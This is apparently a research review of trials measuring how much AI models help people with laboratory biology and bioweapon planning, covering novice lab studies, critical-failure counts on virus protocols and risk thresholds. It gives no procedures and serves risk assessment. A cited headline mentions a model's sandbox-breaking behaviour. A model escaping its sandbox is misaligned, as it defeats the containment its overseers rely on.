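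The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and got the opposite result. The newer model found the information in 90 of 91 runs with the useless message, but in only 72 with the hint. Across all conditions, it finished the task in only 36% of the runs in which it had found the information. It was much better than the older model at the first part of the task and much worse at the second, and the researchers do not explain why.

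With the useless message, Gemini 3.7 Flash finished 44% of its runs, compared with 64% for the older model, even though it had overcome the older model's bottleneck, the search step. This is a counterexample to the compounding argument's usual assumption that better AI raises the success rate at every step, or at least lowers it at none. An evaluator who had tracked only the search step would have predicted a large improvement. The bottleneck can therefore move between generations of the same model family, even on the same task.

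Lengthening a task can mislead researchers in a similar way. In another of the study's tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished four of five runs of the short version and two of five runs of the long one. The long version added a search stage, which only two runs passed. Both of those runs went on to use a password-like secret correctly, so the results don't show that the agent forgot the secret during the longer task. Five runs are very few, but they show how one added obstacle can lower success on a longer task.

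Likewise, a person who fails an early step in a laboratory trial provides no evidence about later steps. The 2025 trial partly avoided this problem by testing its tasks separately.

### Why laboratory work may be different

Software agents can retry quickly and at little expense. AISI estimates that a full run of its 32-step exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An agent can also see that an action failed and try another within the same run, whereas one failure in biology can waste weeks. No defenders respond in AISI's exercise, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Someone making a weapon in secret, by contrast, might be discovered after only a few failures.

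Fast feedback has contributed to the progress that METR measured. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only two. An agent can learn to change course when an error message appears within seconds. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information themselves, and both situations are common in laboratory work.

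To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources and changing conditions. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. If laboratory work followed this pattern, AI's help with it would start at a lower level than its help with tidier work but grow about as fast. However, computers scored even the messiest of these tasks automatically, which isn't possible for most laboratory work.

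Later evidence suggests that gains on such tasks may not carry over so easily. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because researchers need to score them mechanically. Using OpenAI data on how its staff use AI, he finds that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. In METR's November update, models also had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. These examples concern AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about biology.

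An AI's time horizon may also understate how much it can help a person. An agent working alone has to keep a long plan on course, whereas a person in a laboratory can manage the plan and ask the AI a series of short questions. The AI then needs to be reliable only over a few minutes at a time. But the person has to recognise which answers are wrong, and a long procedure may depend on dozens of them. If each of 50 necessary answers is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is only 61%. METR's curve and Hamilton's differ most on whether AI can reach such reliability on short questions.

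## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, step by step and as a whole

The 2025 trial was the largest public trial of AI and hands-on biology when its results came out in February 2026. It scored both individual steps and complete tasks, so we can use its results to test whether the compounding argument holds for people.

### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but the average score on a survey of laboratory experience was below 5 out of 30. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, and then a computer program randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from late June 2025.

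Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result. The newest models became available late in the trial (GPT-5, for example, about two weeks before the end).

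There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, or measuring out very small amounts of liquid, which served as a warm-up
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive over several generations
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much RNA a sample contains

The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Nobody taught them to use the equipment, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to reach a minimum standard in micropipetting, or spend ten days trying, before starting cell culture or cloning. They also had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production.

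The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each one came from. The two couriers who collected the samples did know, but the samples from both groups were mixed before scoring. After the trial ended, the organisers lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target because they had not supplied enough material to reach that target. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new target to favour either group.

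Twenty-five people left early or missed more than four sessions. The main analysis still counts them in their original groups, which preserves the random assignment. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI at least once, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

Righetti, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funding.

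### Results for whole tasks

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome as the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The table shows this outcome and the results for each task. Some counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
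|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

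The interval in the last row extends from a completion rate about a quarter as high with AI as without it to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues tested only whether the AI group did better, and got a P value of 0.76. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

Completion was rarer in both trial groups than 77 forecasters and experts had predicted in a survey beforehand. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey.

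The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI passed cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is still fairly weak evidence, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. Regular attenders in the two groups may also have differed in ways that random assignment did not control, although each group had 64 of them.

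AI also seems to have made cell culture faster. The median time to pass was 31 days with AI and 45 days without, and successful participants typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. Hong and colleagues had planned to analyse time to success, but only as an exploratory outcome. They found no clear difference in time for cloning, virus production, RNA quantification or the three core tasks together.

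The time saved in cell culture could have helped with virus production, which participants could not start until they passed cell culture. The trial allowed about 53 days for cell culture, so someone who passed on day 31 had three weeks left and someone who passed on day 45 had about one. Of the participants who passed, 26% in the AI group produced the virus, compared with 21% in the internet-only group. The risk ratio is 1.23 among these participants and 1.54 among all participants. Much of the AI group's lead in virus production could therefore have come from more of its members passing cell culture.

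### Results for smaller steps

Hong and colleagues also registered a milestone for each task, which people could reach without finishing the task. The AI group reached the milestone more often in cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone.

The table below shows how many people reached each milestone and what share of them went on to finish the task. It leaves out virus production, where people could miss the milestone and still succeed, as at least four in the AI group did.

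| Task | With AI: reached milestone | With AI: finished | Internet only: reached milestone | Internet only: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 53 (91%) | 49 | 42 (86%) |
| Molecular cloning | 22 | 12 (55%) | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| RNA quantification | 14 | 8 (57%) | 7 | 5 (71%) |

The AI group's relative lead grew only in cell culture, where the risk ratio rose from 1.17 at the milestone to 1.25 at the end. The ratio fell from 1.97 to 1.58 in RNA quantification and from 1.21 to 0.85 in cloning, where the AI group finished behind. If AI had raised the success rate by the same proportion at every step, the lead would have grown over the course of every task.

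These numbers are so small that the pattern could be due to chance. AI might also have helped weaker participants, who were less likely to finish, reach the milestone. AI could then have helped at the last step too, even though a smaller share of the AI group's participants who reached it succeeded. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, because random assignment makes the two full groups comparable but not the participants in each who reach a given milestone.

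After the trial, the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21, trailing only at the final step of cloning. Active Site reports that the AI group was ahead on 16 of 17. The two counts agree if Active Site counted only the 17 steps in the core tasks and left out the five in RNA quantification, where the AI group was ahead on every step.

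A lead on 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Within each task, the count at a step includes everyone who later got further, so an early lead tends to persist even if AI gives no help afterwards. Suppose 60 people in one group start a task and 50 in the other, and everyone then has the same 80% chance at each of four steps. The first group would be expected to lead at every step just because more of its members started. The comparisons are also linked across tasks, because the same people took part in all four and more of the AI group qualified to attempt virus production.

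Hong and colleagues partly addressed this problem with an ordinal regression, which compares how far each person got. For each task, it estimates how much AI changes the odds of reaching a more advanced step. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. This analysis was exploratory and assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step. The results for cloning, where the AI group led until the last step, make that assumption doubtful.

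These data suggest that AI helped people start tasks and get further through them. The evidence that its help accumulated from one step to the next is much weaker.

### Multiplying the task rates

Multiplying each group's success rates on the three core tasks predicts that 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet-only group would complete all three.

However, everyone who produced the virus had already passed cell culture, so including the cell culture rate counts that task twice. A fairer calculation multiplies only the rates for cloning and virus production.

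| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three rates multiplied | 2.0% (1.5 people) | 1.2% (0.9 people) |
| Cloning and virus production rates multiplied | 2.8% (2.2 people) | 2.2% (1.7 people) |
| People who completed all three | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Even the fairer calculation predicts about four completions in the whole trial, but there were nine. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, the chance of nine or more people completing both would be less than 1%.

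The same people tended to succeed at both tasks. Of the 23 people who produced the virus, nine (39%) also completed cloning, compared with 17 of the other 130 (13%). Poor attendance explains little of this. All nine people who completed both tasks were among the 128 regular attenders, and if success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect between four and five people in that group to complete both.

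Differences in ability are a more likely reason. Participants took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end of the trial, and those with higher scores were more likely to have passed cell culture. A score one standard deviation (15 points) higher went with nearly twice the odds of passing. Motivation could matter too, as could early success that left more time for other tasks. Whatever the cause, such clustering makes a sudden rise in completions less likely.

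Multiplication predicts too few completions, and it also predicts that the wrong group would do better. By the fairer calculation, the AI group should have completed the core tasks 1.3 times as often as the internet-only group, but it completed them only 0.79 times as often. This happened because only four of the 14 people who produced the virus with AI also completed cloning, compared with five of the nine who produced it without AI. If two more of those 14 had completed cloning, the AI group would have finished ahead, six to five. These numbers are too small for the reversal to be evidence that AI made the tasks harder to combine.

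Because the tasks were separate, the organisers could supply the DNA needed for virus production instead of relying on participants to make it in the cloning task. Ten of the 14 people who produced the virus with AI had not completed cloning. In a continuous project, they would have had to complete it or find a way around it first. A hidden mistake in cloning also could not ruin their virus production, as it might in a real project. We therefore cannot treat 5.2% and 6.6% as success rates for a whole project.

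### Why a 1.42-fold gain did not become 2.9-fold

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They did this after seeing the results. In the model, AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and people differ in a general skill that affects every task. Hong and colleagues compared four versions by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The two that included differences in skill predicted better than the two that didn't, which is further evidence of clustering.

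The chosen model produced the 1.42-fold estimate for a typical task and the 1.32-fold estimate for the three core tasks together. It puts the probability that AI helps at 85.5% for a typical task and 77.8% for completing the core tasks.

Compounding 1.42 over three tasks to get 2.9 assumes that each core task gets the full typical gain. The observed ratios were 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for cloning and 1.54 for virus production, which multiply to only 1.62. The product is lower mainly because AI appeared to give no help with cloning.

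Differences in skill can reduce the combined gain further. Suppose half the people in a group have an 80% chance of passing each of three tasks, and the other half have a 10% chance. If AI doubles everyone's odds of passing each task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the stronger half rises to 89% per task and the weaker half to 18%.

On average, success at a single task rises from 45% to 54%, a 1.19-fold gain. If this gain compounded over three tasks, the share of people who complete all three would rise 1.68-fold. It rises only 1.38-fold, from 26% to 35%. Nearly all the people who complete all three come from the stronger half, which had less room to improve. The weaker half gains far more in relative terms but still almost never completes all three.

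The figures in this example are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever skill varies widely and AI raises everyone's odds by a similar factor. To predict how AI affects completion of a long task, researchers need to know how much it helps the people who are already close to finishing, and the average gain across all participants can be a poor estimate of that.

Both of the model's estimates are also uncertain enough to be compatible with some compounding, with none, or with AI doing slight harm.

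### Where participants got stuck

Hong and colleagues say AI's advice was weakest for cloning. Participants got usable instructions for procedures such as cell culture. Cloning also required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

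*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that looked more closely at this part of the task. The original trial recorded 60 people in the AI group as requesting materials and 56 of them as requesting the correct ones, but many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, with the correct ones among them. Because only 12 people finished, these counts had made the bench work look like the main obstacle. The SecureBio and RAND researchers therefore read participants' notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

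Only 33 had used the correct materials, and 29 of those had also used a suitable method. Among these 29, the success rate for the practical work was 41%, roughly twice the 21% implied by the original figures. Rodriguez and colleagues call this an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong materials or method might also have been worse at the practical work.

If all 60 people had made the right choices and then done as well at the bench as those 29, about 25 of them would have completed cloning instead of 12. That would be a large gain from better advice alone, but two-thirds of the AI group would still have had no finished product. Even if everyone had completed cloning, only the 14 people who produced the virus could have completed all three core tasks, so the completion rate could not have exceeded 18%.

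Both wrong advice and practical difficulty limited the AI group. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written questions, so they expect future trials might find more uplift. However, their counts do not show that AI caused the wrong choices, because people who relied on the internet may have made them just as often.

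How people used the AI may also have mattered. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not clearly more likely to pass cell culture, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could have hidden a benefit from using AI more. Over the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

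### Other laboratory trials

Earlier laboratory studies of AI uplift were small or short. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with no experience of laboratory biology. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five only the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria, in which each day's work depended on the day before. The study therefore comes closer than the 2025 trial to testing one continuous chain of steps, though a much shorter one.

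The table shows how many people passed each day on their first attempt, out of those who had got that far.

| First attempt | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Completed all three days | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Most of the difference arose on the second day. The success rate with AI was 1.25 times the rate without it on day one and 2.4 times on day two, and these gains multiply to the threefold difference in completion. With ten people, this apparent compounding could easily be luck. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

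A second attempt narrowed the difference. Four of the five people with AI then completed the procedure, compared with three of the five without. Laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show how many would have finished on their own.

In earlier practice sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues watched people use a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech. The model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Participants found the video and speech distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but its long answers slowed people down.

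The researchers recommend that future studies divide a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would produce more evidence about later steps, which few novices reach. But a study made only of separate segments cannot show how often people would complete the whole procedure from start to finish. The 2025 trial has the same limitation because its tasks were partly separate.

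Later publications add evidence on what models can do in biology but do not repeat the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites the 2025 trial as evidence on novices' laboratory work and contrasts it with a study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Agents that score better might give better advice when an experiment fails, but the test does not include novices carrying out that advice.

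## Trials scored on written plans and computer tasks

A laboratory trial can take more than a year and can cover only the steps an ethics board will allow. Developers therefore use written tasks for much of their testing with people. Participants write a plan or laboratory protocol, and experts grade it, often alongside work from a comparison group without AI. The writing takes only days, so a developer can repeat the trial for new models, and the plans can cover every stage of an attack. But the grade is a surrogate endpoint, an easier-to-measure substitute for the outcome that matters.

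### How experts grade a plan

One kind of grade is a partial-credit score, which is the share of points a plan earns on a rubric listing what a good plan should cover. This measures progress on separate steps, but a plan can earn most of the points and still be useless. For example, a plan that gets 17 of 18 essential points (94%) right would fail.

For that reason graders also count critical failures, the errors that would each sink the plan. A workable plan has none.

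Experts can also judge the plan as a whole. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked specialists to rate feasibility from 0 (fundamental errors at several steps) to 3 (a credible route from start to finish that a motivated expert could follow without major changes). They separately rated how much the model had helped, from 0 to 4. Grading the whole plan comes closest to measuring end-to-end success, but it also depends most on the grader's opinion.

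One weakness of rubrics is that they can reward thoroughness on the page. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.77 on an automated virology planning task, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small sub-steps on the rubric, and does not think the newer model is less capable.

### The 2024 studies

OpenAI and RAND each published a planning study in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The tasks covered five stages, from the first idea to release. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND had small teams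 plan an attack over several weeks. Its graders found no statistically significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made with only the internet.

OpenAI scored each stage separately, so its results could not show whether anyone's five answers fitted together. RAND's graders judged whole plans, but the study had so few teams that it could have missed a large effect.

### The plan-writing trial for Claude Opus 4

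Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes a 2025 trial with a larger effect. Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

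| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

As a guide, Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and considered a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards and released the model with them as a precaution.

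No AI group in this trial could have reached the upper line, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given a ratio of only 4. The ratio also depends on how well the comparison group does. If that group had scored 15%, the same plans written with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 4.2, and a swing of that size is quite possible with eight to ten people in a group. If the ± figures are margins of error on the averages, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's lines.

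The ratio also depends on the rubric. If Deloitte had added 25 easy marks to a 100-mark rubric and everyone had earned them, the ratio for Opus 4 would have fallen from about 2.5 to 1.8, even with the same plans. Deloitte did revise its rubric between rounds, and under the updated version the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53.

A ratio of scores also differs from a risk ratio. Every participant in the trial made critical failures, so no group produced a workable plan by the graders' standard. Participants with Opus 4 covered two and a half times as much of the rubric, but this is weak evidence of how much more likely they were to succeed. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. It still applied a similar threshold, to be cautious.

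### Virology protocols from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic has also run a harder, narrower test with more knowledgeable participants. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, wrote a complete protocol for producing a challenging virus. The rubric has 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates, each for an error that would make the whole procedure fail.

The results below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and the one it published two months later for Mythos Preview.

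| AI used | Days allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) | Share of gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 63% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | 76% |

The average roughly halved between the first model and the last, but it did not fall steadily. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5, and had lower rubric scores (0.52 against 0.61). Anthropic suggests that the shorter deadline may explain some of this. Luck may explain the rest, because each group had only ten people. If the counts vary about as much as random counts usually do, a gap of one failure between two groups of ten is less than one standard error.

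The improvement with Mythos Preview is more convincing, though still based on only 12 people. Anthropic reports that they wrote significantly better protocols than the six people in the internet-only group, and better ones on average than people with Opus 4.6. But the best protocols matter most for this kind of risk, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6. All but two participants had at least four critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

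Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols as an agent, with no person involved. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists had with the same model. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, reports average rubric scores from 0.27 for the internet-only group to 0.68 for the agent. So on this measure, people with PhD-level training added little or nothing to what the model could write by itself, although five runs are too few to be sure.

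Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical failures on this test as an important signal of growing capability. In February 2026, after more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it said better represents the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. Mythos Preview's April result of 4.3 would have counted as a warning under the old threshold but is well above the new one. Anthropic published the change before it published that result, so there is no sign that it lowered the threshold to let this model pass.

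Not all of the later system cards include the protocol trial. Anthropic did not list it among the tests for Mythos 5 and relied on other exercises with people. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports only automated biology tests, because the company judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

All these trials used versions of Claude without the usual safeguards, so they estimate what someone could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. Ordinary users get less help. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, the broadly available version of Anthropic's November 2026 model, block most biology research tasks and pass them to Opus 5.

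### What an average of 4.3 failures implies

A fall from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 looks modest, since both numbers are far from zero. The compounding argument gives a reason to take it more seriously. Suppose that failures are independent of each other and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. If plans average m failures, the share of plans with none is then

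P = exp(−m)

This is the earlier formula P = exp(−nh), with the average number of failures in place of nh. With an average of 6.6 failures, 0.14% of plans would be flawless, and with an average of 4.3, 1.4% would be. Cutting the average by about a third would therefore make flawless plans ten times as common, but in a trial with 12 people, every plan would probably be flawed at either average.

Under the same formula, Anthropic's old warning level, an average of 4.5 failures, would mean about one flawless plan in 90. The new level, an average of 1.8, would mean about one in six, so the warning now comes only when flawless plans are fairly common.

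However, the Poisson assumption is probably wrong, and the answer depends heavily on how failures are actually distributed across plans. The table shows five illustrative distributions that average 4.3 failures out of 18.

| How the failures fall | Share of flawless plans |
|---|---|
| Every plan fails the same four gates, and some fail a fifth | 0% |
| Each gate is equally hard, and failures are independent | 0.7% |
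| Failures follow a Poisson distribution | 1.4% |
| Half the plans average 1 failure and half average 7.6 | 18% |
| Each plan fails either every gate or none | 76% |

The last row shows only the limiting case, which the actual results rule out. The other rows are harder to rule out. If people differ a lot in skill, or in how well they use the AI, the good plans will have far fewer failures than the average, and some may have none. If nearly everyone fails at the same few gates, no plan will be flawless until something changes at those gates.

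The published counts slightly favour the second possibility. The agent's five protocols each had between three and five critical failures. If the failures were Poisson-distributed with a mean of 4.0, all five counts would fall in that range only about 5% of the time. The biologists' counts are also a little bunched. With a mean of 4.3, we would expect four or five of the 12 biologists to have fewer than four failures. Only two did, though a gap that small could easily be chance. Counts would bunch like this if Mythos Preview gave the same bad advice at the same points each time.

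If that is what happened, flawless protocols are even rarer than 1.4%, but they could also become common more suddenly than the formula predicts, because a new model that fixed three or four recurring errors could make many failing protocols flawless at once. Checking whether it happened would require data on which gates each plan failed, and the averages do not include that.

The average number of errors per protocol roughly halved between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, which came out 11 months apart. Under the Poisson assumption, it would have to halve between two and three more times before half of all protocols were flawless, which would take two years or more at the same rate. This estimate is uncertain because the people with Mythos Preview had an extra day, the two results in between run against the trend, and the next errors may be harder to remove than the last ones.

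Anthropic stresses that a significant gap remains between protocol and execution even when the protocol is perfect, because the work is difficult even for experts. However, the count of critical failures could understate what people can achieve, because it treats every error as final. The participants had 16 hours and no chance to see their protocols fail, whereas someone in a laboratory might notice a failure and retry.

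### Whether any plan would work as a whole

In Anthropic's broader trials, experts judge the whole plan, and the results have been more reassuring than the rubric scores. Alongside the protocol trial, ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed scenario for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic had decided that even one plan would be notable if graders judged it both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable. No plan met both conditions. Graders found technical gaps in even the best submissions and thought the overall results were similar to those for earlier models.

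The finding covers only plans that met both conditions, so it would leave out a plan that a skilled participant wrote with little help from the AI, even if that plan was likely to succeed. The distinction makes little difference here, because Anthropic also reports that no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Specialists consistently constructed scenarios that were largely feasible, so the task was possible, and the model had not brought trained biologists up to the level of specialists.

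In the protocol trial, people using Mythos Preview made fewer critical failures than people using its predecessors had, but in the scenario trial graders saw no comparable advance in whole scenarios. One explanation is the compounding argument, since steps may improve for some time before they produce any complete plan. Another is that the two tasks require different abilities. The protocol was for a published procedure, so a model could gather and organise what others had written. The scenario required judgement about which ideas were workable, and the graders noted that the model would elaborate a participant's hopeless idea without questioning it. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and if it is right, better protocols are no reason to expect a sudden improvement in whole scenarios.

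An earlier trial with Opus 4.6 had a similar outcome. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours writing reports on new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the group with AI scored about twice as high, but that graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 did not help significantly more than Opus 4.5.

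For Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the design to five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. This imitates a serious group better, because members can cover for each other's weaknesses. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least at acquisition and production. Experts found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic's experts also complained that Mythos 5 underestimates how failures in laboratory work compound over a long programme. Its first plans were too optimistic, and reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw them. A person who trusts such a plan may start work greatly overestimating the chance of finishing. This could waste an attacker's time, but it could also encourage someone who would otherwise have given up to try.

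The strongest result for Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours. Two of the three non-expert teams beat all three expert teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic thinks the result suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the experts' advantage.

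That is a large claim to base on six teams. If expertise made no difference and the ranking were random, non-experts would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not show how far ahead the experts would have been without it. The estimated time savings are still impressive, and if they are roughly right, they affect how many attempts a group can make as well as the quality of each.

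### Novices on computer tasks

Most of the plan-writing trials since Opus 4 have used trained biologists, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published it in February 2026. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Some had AI models and others had only the internet, and they could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

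Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices with AI.

This is by far the clearest evidence that AI helps novices with biology. Even the lower end of the interval is a large gain, and scoring problems that have right answers depends less on the grader's opinion than scoring a plan does. Part of the contrast with the 2025 laboratory trial may come from the kind of work, since people at a bench have to carry out an answer as well as find it.

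The gain is also weak evidence of how people would do on a chain of tasks. Each problem comes with the information needed to start it, so a mistake on one cannot spoil the next. Nobody has to notice an earlier error, decide what to do next or combine results. Average accuracy also doesn't show how concentrated successes are in the same people. If novices with AI had a 42% pass rate on each of five tasks, about 1.3% would pass all five if their results on the tasks were independent, and 42% would if the same people passed every task.

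In Anthropic's testing, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better, but it did worse on a complete project. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to run a protein-design project that should have ended with 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 dropped one of the project's main requirements and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing.

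There were only three runs, and the Opus 5 tested was an early version, so the result is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. But it shows how a model can match another on separate tasks and still fall far behind on a whole project. The failure was in managing the project, which none of the separate tests required. A novice working with AI also has to manage the project, and may do it better or worse than Opus 5 did.

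### Small groups and uncertain graders

Outside reviewers have urged Anthropic to expand its trials with people, develop new tests with outside groups and get independent assessments of chemical and biological risk. Their essay on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examines the risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model. The reviewers were mainly concerned with whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers, since Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help less-skilled people with known weapons.

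The numbers above are a good reason to run larger trials. Anthropic's groups have ranged from five teams to a dozen people, and one comparison group had six. Trials that small can detect a doubling of rubric scores, but they provide very little evidence about how often anyone would produce a workable plan.

Adding participants would not fix the problems with grading. Anthropic's experts can only judge whether a plan looks workable, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test Mythos 5's designs in a laboratory. Some of the more alarming verdicts also came from people grading their own work. The specialists who tested Mythos 5 rated the scenarios they had developed with it as largely feasible, while outside graders found critical gaps in every plan from the trial with five teams. The specialists knew more than the teams did, so both verdicts may be right, but nobody can tell how much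 of the difference is due to who did the grading.

Another weakness of uplift ratings is that experts who tested Mythos Preview tended to find it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One of them pointed out to Anthropic that this may be partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. Human graders can be inconsistent even on short questions. In 2025 Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model, and Anthropic warned that human grading made the test unreliable.

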